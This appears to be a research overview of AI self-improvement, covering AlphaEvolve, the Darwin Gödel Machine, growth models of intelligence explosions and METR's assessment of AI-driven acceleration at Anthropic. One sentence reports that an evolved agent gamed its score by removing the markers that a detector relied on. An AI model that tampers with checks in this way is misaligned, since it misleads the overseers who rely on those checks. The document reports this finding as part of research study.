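Repeated savings would add up slowly. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1 per cent, or about 17 years at one cut every three months. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say they take months to improve the next AlphaEvolve. The saving also does little to make the next model better at finding further savings. If Google used it for 1 per cent more training compute, the loss would fall by about 0.05 per cent under OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-3.

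The saving in engineers' time may matter more. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to improve such a kernel from several months of expert work to days of automated experiments. By 2026 it had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company report on the system's first year. The report also credits AlphaEvolve with doubling the training speed of a model at the payments company Klarna. That is a far larger gain than Gemini's, perhaps because specialists had already optimised Gemini's training heavily.

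AlphaEvolve can help only with problems whose answers a computer can score. Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation, and it rules out most experiments that people must carry out by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve does not change its own search code, which people wrote. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that could rewrite all of its code, including the part that decides on rewrites. His Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. The proof would guarantee an improvement by the machine's own standard, but nobody can prove such things about a realistic AI system. Whether a new testing tool helps a coding program, for example, depends on how the program's language model happens to use it.

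Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions and lets it act on files. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 problems, then on up to 190 more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores poorly.

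After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full test. The agents had learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, replace short pieces of text, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

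Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to measure their effect. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 problems.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20 | 14 |
| No archive: each agent edits only the latest working version | 23 | 14 |
| No self-modification: the first agent makes every edit | 39 | 28 |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30 |
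| Full system | 50 | 38 |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad edit damaged every later agent built on it. Two agents in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Self-modification helped less than the archive. When the first agent stayed fixed and made all the edits to other agents, the system still achieved about 60 per cent of the full gain, though progress soon slowed. In these tests, letting improved agents make the edits added the remaining 10 or 11 points. On the Polyglot sample, 10 points is only five problems, but three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

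A second measurement gives more direct evidence of genuine, though limited, self-modification. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit, so the evolved agents were better at modifying agents without breaking them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the program around the language model but never the model's connection strengths, so it improved by making better use of abilities the model already had. In October 2024 Anthropic, which developed the model used in the SWE-bench run, had reported 49 per cent on the full benchmark with a simple program its engineers wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to reach roughly the same level from a deliberately basic start. It rediscovered good engineering practice without being told what it was, but it did not get better results than people had with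 the same model.

Agents sometimes gamed their score: in a side experiment on invented tool results, one agent removed the markers that the detector relied on.

### Whether the gains transfer, level off or compound

Zhang and colleagues put different models into the first and best agents and tested them again, to check whether the evolved program's advantage depended on one particular model.

| Agent evolved on | Model used in the new test | First agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
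|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The SWE-bench improvements transferred well to other models, but the Polyglot improvements hardly transferred at all. The Polyglot run had used o3-mini, which started far below the Claude models, so evolution probably fixed weaknesses that the Claude models did not have. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

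Later systems changed how the search picks parents and how much of itself an agent can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50 per cent but its offspring score 47, while another scores 45 and its offspring score 55. Selection by descendants would choose the second agent despite its lower score. Wenyi Wang and colleagues, who developed the system, reported in 2025 that an agent's own score is often a poor guide to how well its descendants do. This weakens a central assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine, that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself.

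The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which creates new tools while it works on a software problem. That makes it adaptable, but tools built for one problem produce lasting growth only if later agents inherit them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, made the modification procedure itself editable, and that this improved performance on several kinds of task. Such a system is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, though it uses tests instead of proofs.

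Gains could compound when agents can edit the procedure that improves them, but this ability alone does not show that they do. If gains compounded, the lead of self-modifying agents over agents edited by a fixed program would keep widening with more rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine led by 11 points after 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving. A percentage score is a poor measure of compounding because it must level off as it approaches 100. To test for compounding, researchers would need a supply of harder problems and would have to keep the model and computing budget fixed.

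Even then, the fixed model would limit what the search could generate. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the code that trains their own model, and Novikov and colleagues suggest training new models on what AlphaEvolve discovers. Either step would extend the loop to the model itself, but each round would then include a training run, which takes much more compute. Mathematical models of growth can be used to study how quickly the returns from such a loop diminish.

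### Searching for artificial life and building societies of agents

Artificial life researchers have used the same kinds of model to search for interesting simulated worlds. In 2024 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL). It uses a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with descriptions, to judge images of a simulation.

ASAL can look for a simulation that matches a phrase, a collection of simulations that look as different from one another as possible, or a simulation that keeps changing. For the third kind of search, the model turns each picture of the simulation into a list of numbers, which the computer uses to compare the picture with the most similar earlier one. A simulation scores well if it keeps producing pictures unlike any earlier ones and badly if it repeats itself.

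Kumar and colleagues applied this last search to all 262,144 rules of a family of cellular automata that includes the Game of Life, in which simple rules produce moving and interacting patterns. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent. John Conway, its inventor, had chosen its rules by hand after much trial and error. Its high rank therefore suggests that the measure captures something people also find interesting, though a simulated world can look new without containing anything more capable.

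*TerraLingua* (2026) criticises searches over simulator designs for producing interesting behaviour without explaining it. It instead simulates a society of agents driven by language models. The agents have no assigned goals. They live on a grid, where they move, gather food, exchange energy, talk, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that other agents can read and modify, even after the writer has died.

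The language models' weights are frozen, so what agents learn can accumulate only in their surroundings. These texts let agents pass on knowledge, much as people do with books. A separate language-model system, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the records without intervening. *TerraLingua* reports cooperative norms, a division of labour, attempts at government, and branching families of texts in which later ones build on earlier ones.

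The agents had far richer material to work with than Tierra's programs, but this makes the results harder to interpret. Language models are trained on many texts about laws, committees and shared work, so agents that set up a government may be repeating human history more than inventing anything. The observer learned from similar texts and may recognise familiar institutions too readily. Better evidence of growth would be a text that lets new agents solve a problem the same model could not solve without it, followed by later texts that build on that advance.

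### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim for this line of research in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They define a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer, who sees them in order and tries to predict later ones. The products are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, later products eventually become harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes a given product easier to predict.

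An example with invented losses, in bits, shows both conditions:

| Products seen so far | Loss on product 20 | Loss on product 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 15 | 2 | 5 |

The loss rises across each row, so the products are novel, and falls down each column, so they are learnable. A clock fails the first condition because it soon becomes predictable, while random noise fails the second because more history does not make it easier to predict.

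The definition lets researchers measure open-endedness, which had been a vague idea, but the result depends on the observer they choose. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero learning Go. An expert can keep learning from its games after an average player has stopped understanding them, so AlphaZero remains open-ended for longer to the expert.

The paper supports the claim in its title by arguing, roughly, that a model trained on a fixed collection of human data will eventually stop producing anything surprising. A system that surpasses people in general must produce solutions they could not have predicted, and those solutions are useful only if people can learn from them.

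Superhuman performance at a single task does not require open-endedness. A frozen copy of AlphaZero would still beat every human player. AlphaEvolve improved on Strassen's method by pursuing a fixed target, and that result would remain valid if Google never ran the system again. Hughes and colleagues make their claim about general ability, where it is more plausible. But if "superhuman" includes making new discoveries indefinitely, the need for open-endedness follows almost from the definition. If it means only outperforming people at every present task, a system could in principle qualify and then stop improving.

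The claim is more useful as advice on building such a system. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports part of that advice, since it made almost no progress without its archive and less progress when it always chose the best agent as the parent. But both experiments used a fixed set of problems, so they show the value of keeping varied solutions and do not test whether such a system needs an endless supply of new goals.

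A superhuman system could also keep making discoveries that its human observers cannot learn from, and by this definition it would no longer be open-ended to them. Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that a system could act as its own observer. It would then need some outside check, because it could get better at predicting its products even if they were of no use to anyone.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tested a related ability by rewarding agents for seeking experiences that were hard to predict at first but became predictable through learning. They compared each agent's errors with those of a copy that had stopped learning. Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep finding such experiences. Deep linear networks, which lack the non-linear steps that let a network represent complicated patterns, did better and improved with size. The task was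 artificial and far simpler than anything a language model does, but the results suggest that a network can lose the ability to keep learning even when there is more to learn.

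## Mathematical models of self-sustaining growth

AI systems already contribute to their own successors. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut the training time of the models that power it by 1 per cent. Such contributions lead to acceleration only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts an economic model of innovation to work out how much easier the next one must become, and roughly estimates where AI research stands relative to that threshold.

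### The condition for acceleration

The model follows two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how far a given amount of training compute goes, so a method that reaches the same capability with half the compute doubles A. The compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means that A rose 700-fold by that measure. Capability, C, depends on both A and the amount of training compute. (C stood for compute in earlier formulas.)

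When A rises, AI systems become more capable and find further improvements in A faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. The level of A also affects its growth directly, because researchers can build on existing algorithms but have already used up the ideas that were easiest to find. This direct effect is the only loop in the original model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

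The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one-percent change in an input. Elasticities multiply along a loop, and separate loops add up:

total elasticity = (A → new improvements) + (A → C) × (C → new improvements)

Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A directly raises the rate of new improvements by 0.3 per cent. It also raises C by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in C raises the rate by 0.8 per cent. The total effect on the rate is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 per cent. Algorithms keep getting better in this example, but by a smaller percentage each year. With human researchers and computers held constant, growth speeds up by itself only if the total effect exceeds 1 per cent.

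The equation dA/dt = A^ε shows the difference, where ε is the total elasticity and A starts at 1. The table gives the time each doubling takes, in arbitrary units.

| Doubling | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tenth | 2.59 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| All ten together | 15.0 | 6.9 | 3.75 |

The first doublings take similar times in all three cases, so the cases are hard to tell apart from a short record of progress. After ten doublings the difference is large. At ε = 1.2, A would reach infinity at time 5, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

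Even if AI did all the research, the total could be below 1, because improvements might become harder to find too quickly. The intelligence explosion that Good predicted would then not happen.

The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, but somebody has to build and train an improved system before it can work on the next one. The research organisation Forethought examined this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If each generation takes at least a month, there are at most twelve a year, and capability cannot reach infinity in finite time however large the improvements are. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but reaching infinity in finite time would require the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero.

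### An estimate for current AI research

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues combined human labour, AI labour and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. The condition then becomes:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which A eventually rises for each 1 per cent of extra effort. They assumed that efficiency and effort were both tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. For the last term they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. They assumed that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as the equivalent extra compute.

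The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. At that level, the extra research improves algorithms by about 15 per cent, which adds roughly one more ECI point, and the process can repeat without the gains shrinking.

They estimated the actual effect at 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which matches a 9 per cent gain per point compounded over 16 points.

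The condition was therefore not met, but a loop too weak to sustain growth alone can still amplify an outside improvement, such as a new idea from a human researcher. At 9 per cent, each ECI point eventually leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3 points, including the original point.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. In the next table, research effort always triples each year, and only the rate of algorithmic improvement varies. The rates are published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

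| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, by Anson Ho at Epoch AI, covers all of a model's development, whereas the other two cover only its main training phase. If Ho's estimate is right, 9 per cent would be enough.

But 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and faster engineers do not make experiments run faster. One study attributed about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' pay. If labour makes up a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or 1.59, which is only 3 per cent per ECI point.

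An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by a third and the last eight tripled it. The total increase would still be fourfold, but the gain per point would have risen from about 4 per cent to the threshold of about 15 per cent. This split is hypothetical, but there are signs that the loop is strengthening. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

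Spending data could provide a better estimate. Under one set of assumptions, an extra ECI point has the same effect as adding 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. For that to raise total research effort by 15 per cent, the computing that runs those workers would have to account for between half and all of research spending. Companies have not published the current share, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to that range.

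### Improving software on a fixed stock of chips

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI progress could accelerate once AI can do every part of AI research, even if nobody adds more chips.

Their example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the three doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates whenever each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

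Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research done so far. In their model, r exceeds 1 exactly when the total elasticity does. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even though each doubling takes longer than the last, software improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

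Epoch AI estimated r in fields with measurable progress. Its central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson adjusted upwards for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training phase, which gave a range of 1 to 4. Because all this progress took place while computers were also getting faster, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. They judged acceleration fairly likely, although that range extends well below 1.

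In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that accounting for compute could push the return below 1. In their figures for AI laboratories, algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, labour 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold. With two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on labour, the return is about 0.96. If the stock of chips then stays fixed, only labour's third contributes to growth, and the return drops to about 0.3.

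Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, so if efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Small experiments can be informative, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The reply is weaker for improvements that help only in very large models, such as the move to transformers.

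Training time is a separate constraint, because even a thousand brilliant researchers have to wait if each new system takes months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the system. Each generation would then improve less than it could have, but the next one could follow sooner.

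These results are compatible with the 9 per cent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues studied AI that assists human researchers, while Eth and Davidson assume AI that can replace them. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough once AI does much more of the work.

### Bottlenecks

Any of these elasticities can fall if an input that AI does not improve becomes scarce. Suppose two training steps each account for half the cost, and AI improves only one. Making that step ten times cheaper reduces the total cost to 55 per cent. Making it a thousand times cheaper reduces the total to just over 50 per cent, and further progress on that step cannot bring it below half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that ends when the step AI does not improve dominates the cost.

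Human labour would be a bottleneck if AI could write and run experiments but not decide which were worth running. An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests how quickly gains can run out. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors had made progress at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending on a run reached the low thousands of dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and later models may well do better.

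A shortage of experimental compute could hold back progress even if AI's judgement were excellent. Nobody knows to what extent better thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how laboratories respond to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams would be a much better test, though an expensive one.

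Data could also limit the loop, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can generate its own checked training material in mathematics and programming. AI research involves a lot of programming, so the core loop may have enough data to continue while other abilities lag. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a split between narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce most economic value. Algorithms could improve faster and faster, which would satisfy the condition for A, while AI became only slightly better at other work, such as running a hospital.

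More capable systems earn more revenue, which can relieve some bottlenecks by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model but do not estimate its strength. As a rough guide, each year AI companies' revenue has been tripling and the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points. If capability caused all of that revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 7 or 8 per cent. Spending the extra revenue on training compute would then return about half a point for each point gained. Adding the 0.56 from the core loop gives a total of about 1. These assumptions are generous, since investors provide much of the money and revenue also grows for other reasons. The growth would also require more and more chips, so it would not be self-sustaining if the amount of hardware were fixed.

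### What scaling laws add to the model

Scaling laws describe how capability increases with efficiency. The increase looks small when capability is measured by loss. Under OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-3, doubling effective compute lowers loss by only about 3 per cent. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a post on the forum LessWrong, infers that the returns to scaling up existing models are below 1, so scaling alone is unlikely to produce a rapid takeoff.

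The inference depends on how loss relates to research ability. The same loss curve is compatible with different elasticities of research with respect to efficiency. The elasticity is about 0.05 if a 3 per cent drop in loss raises research output by 3 per cent, and 1 if the same drop doubles research output. The post's main stated uncertainty is a version of this problem, namely how much a lower loss helps a system obtain more compute.

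Greater efficiency can also speed up research without lowering the loss. If running a model takes half as much computation, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson's example uses this mechanism, which a curve of loss against training compute does not show.

The ECI avoids some of these problems because it measures performance on tasks, but it does not measure research ability directly either. Its scale is partly a matter of convention, but changing the scale would not affect whether the condition holds, because the condition depends only on the number of points efficiency adds multiplied by how much each point contributes to research. If Epoch had made each point half as large, efficiency would add twice as many points and each would contribute half as much.

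Scaling research creates another difficulty for a laboratory with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues' work on transformers suggests that some real improvements behave a little like this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large models because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, researchers might look for methods that work better with small amounts of compute.

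### Thorstad's and Naam's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that proponents of an intelligence explosion assume growth rates they cannot justify, and that a prediction this unusual needs very strong evidence. He expects ideas to become harder to find, bottlenecks to slow the process, and physical limits to rule out some routes.

He also criticises Chalmers for assuming that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems, which is an assumption about one of the elasticities in the loop. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy ideas were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries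 may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines.

Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find counts less against accelerating growth than it first appears to. He cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over that period, chip density doubled about every two years, or some 21 times in all. Sustaining that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of density. If better chips had increased research effort in proportion, that would have been more than enough for growth to accelerate. They did not, because chip research also needed people and factories, and this mattered more than the falling productivity.

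Thorstad's objection about performance has a similar weakness. He points out that exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the expected ratio of points won to points lost, and neither the rating nor the ratio measures the ability to do research.

His point about sustained growth is harder to answer. A famous model from 1960 fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion. Likewise, a total elasticity above 1 today might not stay above 1 for the next ten doublings. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that Davidson co-wrote in reply to such criticism, distinguishes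 a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. An acceleration that lasted only a few doublings could still be dangerous, but evidence for it would not show that AI could go on to far exceed people.

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve itself with increasing autonomy but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he estimates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The 9 per cent estimate from Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of only 1.8. Counting labour as a third of research effort raises it to 5.3, so plausible assumptions can produce a factor within Naam's range or well below it.

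If the loop doubled in strength every year, it would reach the required factor of five to ten in a little over two to three and a half years. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that new data could change his conclusion. Other evidence from the same autumn is mixed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that METR guessed that AI had caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

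Much of the disagreement concerns what happens when a company runs many copies of an AI researcher. Eth and Davidson's example assumes that two copies do twice the work of one. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that experiments with groups of agents contradict this, because more agents solve many problems faster but add less and less on harder ones. A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* similarly objected that two identical AI systems are not like two researchers with different ideas and training. One of the paper's authors replied that copies can retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted that the first few copies might add their full value, but said that a company staffed only by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots. If that is right,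 the elasticity would fall as the number of copies grew.

### The missing estimates for artificial life

Artificial life research has not produced an estimate of any of these elasticities. To calculate one, researchers would have to measure how a population's rate of improvement changes as the population improves, with the hardware and rules fixed. The experiments with Tierra, Avida and BFF recorded which programs evolved and how long they took to appear, which is not enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, because its evolved agents were better than the original at producing working offspring, but this single comparison cannot show how the advantage changes over many generations.

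Living bacteria do provide a number. The power law that fitted the *E. coli* populations in Lenski's long-running experiment can be rewritten as a growth equation, where w is fitness:

dw/dt ∝ w^(−9.5)

A 1 per cent rise in fitness therefore cuts the rate of further improvement by about 9 per cent. The total elasticity is −9.5, far below the threshold of 1, yet the populations kept improving for decades. Fitness measures how fast the bacteria multiply, not how well they evolve, so this elasticity is a poor guide to machines that can do research.

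## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

The growth models depend on how much AI speeds up research, and only the laboratories have the data to measure that. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup.

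### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

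The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first.

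With the break at October 2025, the second slope was 1.9 times the first (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) put the second slope at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. At the later rate, Anthropic's models gain about as much in one year as they did in the two years before October 2025. At the two ends of the confidence interval, one year at the later rate would equal 18 months or nearly three years of earlier progress.

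METR's overall judgement has a wider margin of error than the statistics. Most of the team thought the pace had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if it had really increased by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within the team.

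### What caused the speed-up

METR was confident that something other than faster growth in training compute had made the index rise more steeply, though compute may still have been growing.

Ho and colleagues attributed about 60 per cent of earlier progress in language models to more compute and 40 per cent to better algorithms. If the same division held at Anthropic, compute supplied roughly 9 of the original 15 points a year and everything else supplied roughly 6. If compute still supplied 9 points after October 2025, everything else must have supplied about 20, more than three times as much as before. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because it would probably require a remarkable increase in some input other than compute.

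*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's best guess that the use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the earlier pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR thought other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

This is the least certain of the main findings. METR could not compare Anthropic's research that year with the same research done without AI, so it had to infer AI's share by ruling out other explanations and asking the people involved. A few unusually good ideas from human researchers would be hard to distinguish from a general improvement due to AI, especially over a single year.

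Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists people and does little research entirely by itself. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would stop progress within the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

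### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on missing material, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to fit the evidence together, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

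The index covers well-specified tasks, where success can be defined in advance. AI companies can train directly on such tasks, so scores on them may rise faster than general usefulness. For example, METR's *Notes* cite its finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR evaluation of public models, reports that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve.

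The baseline affects the ratio as much as recent progress does. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be an acceleration of about 1.5 times.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

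A single large improvement can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and one year an unusually large model adds another 14. The company's gain that year is the same as if its models improved by 29 points every year, but the next year they would gain only 15.

Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its earlier Opus models, may have provided such a jump. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone are compatible with a jump at Mythos and no change in the trend, but says the unreleased ones rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's chart using different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. dprkay made these plots quickly with Claude's help, so they carry less weight than METR's analysis, but they show that the data can support a smaller lasting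 acceleration.

METR could also have underestimated the change. Some of the growth rates it examined had increased further in recent months, and a single straight line fitted to the data since October 2025 would hide that increase. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects outside the laboratory.

### Anthropic's response

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming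 weeks.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of ordinary progress in one. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it and progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

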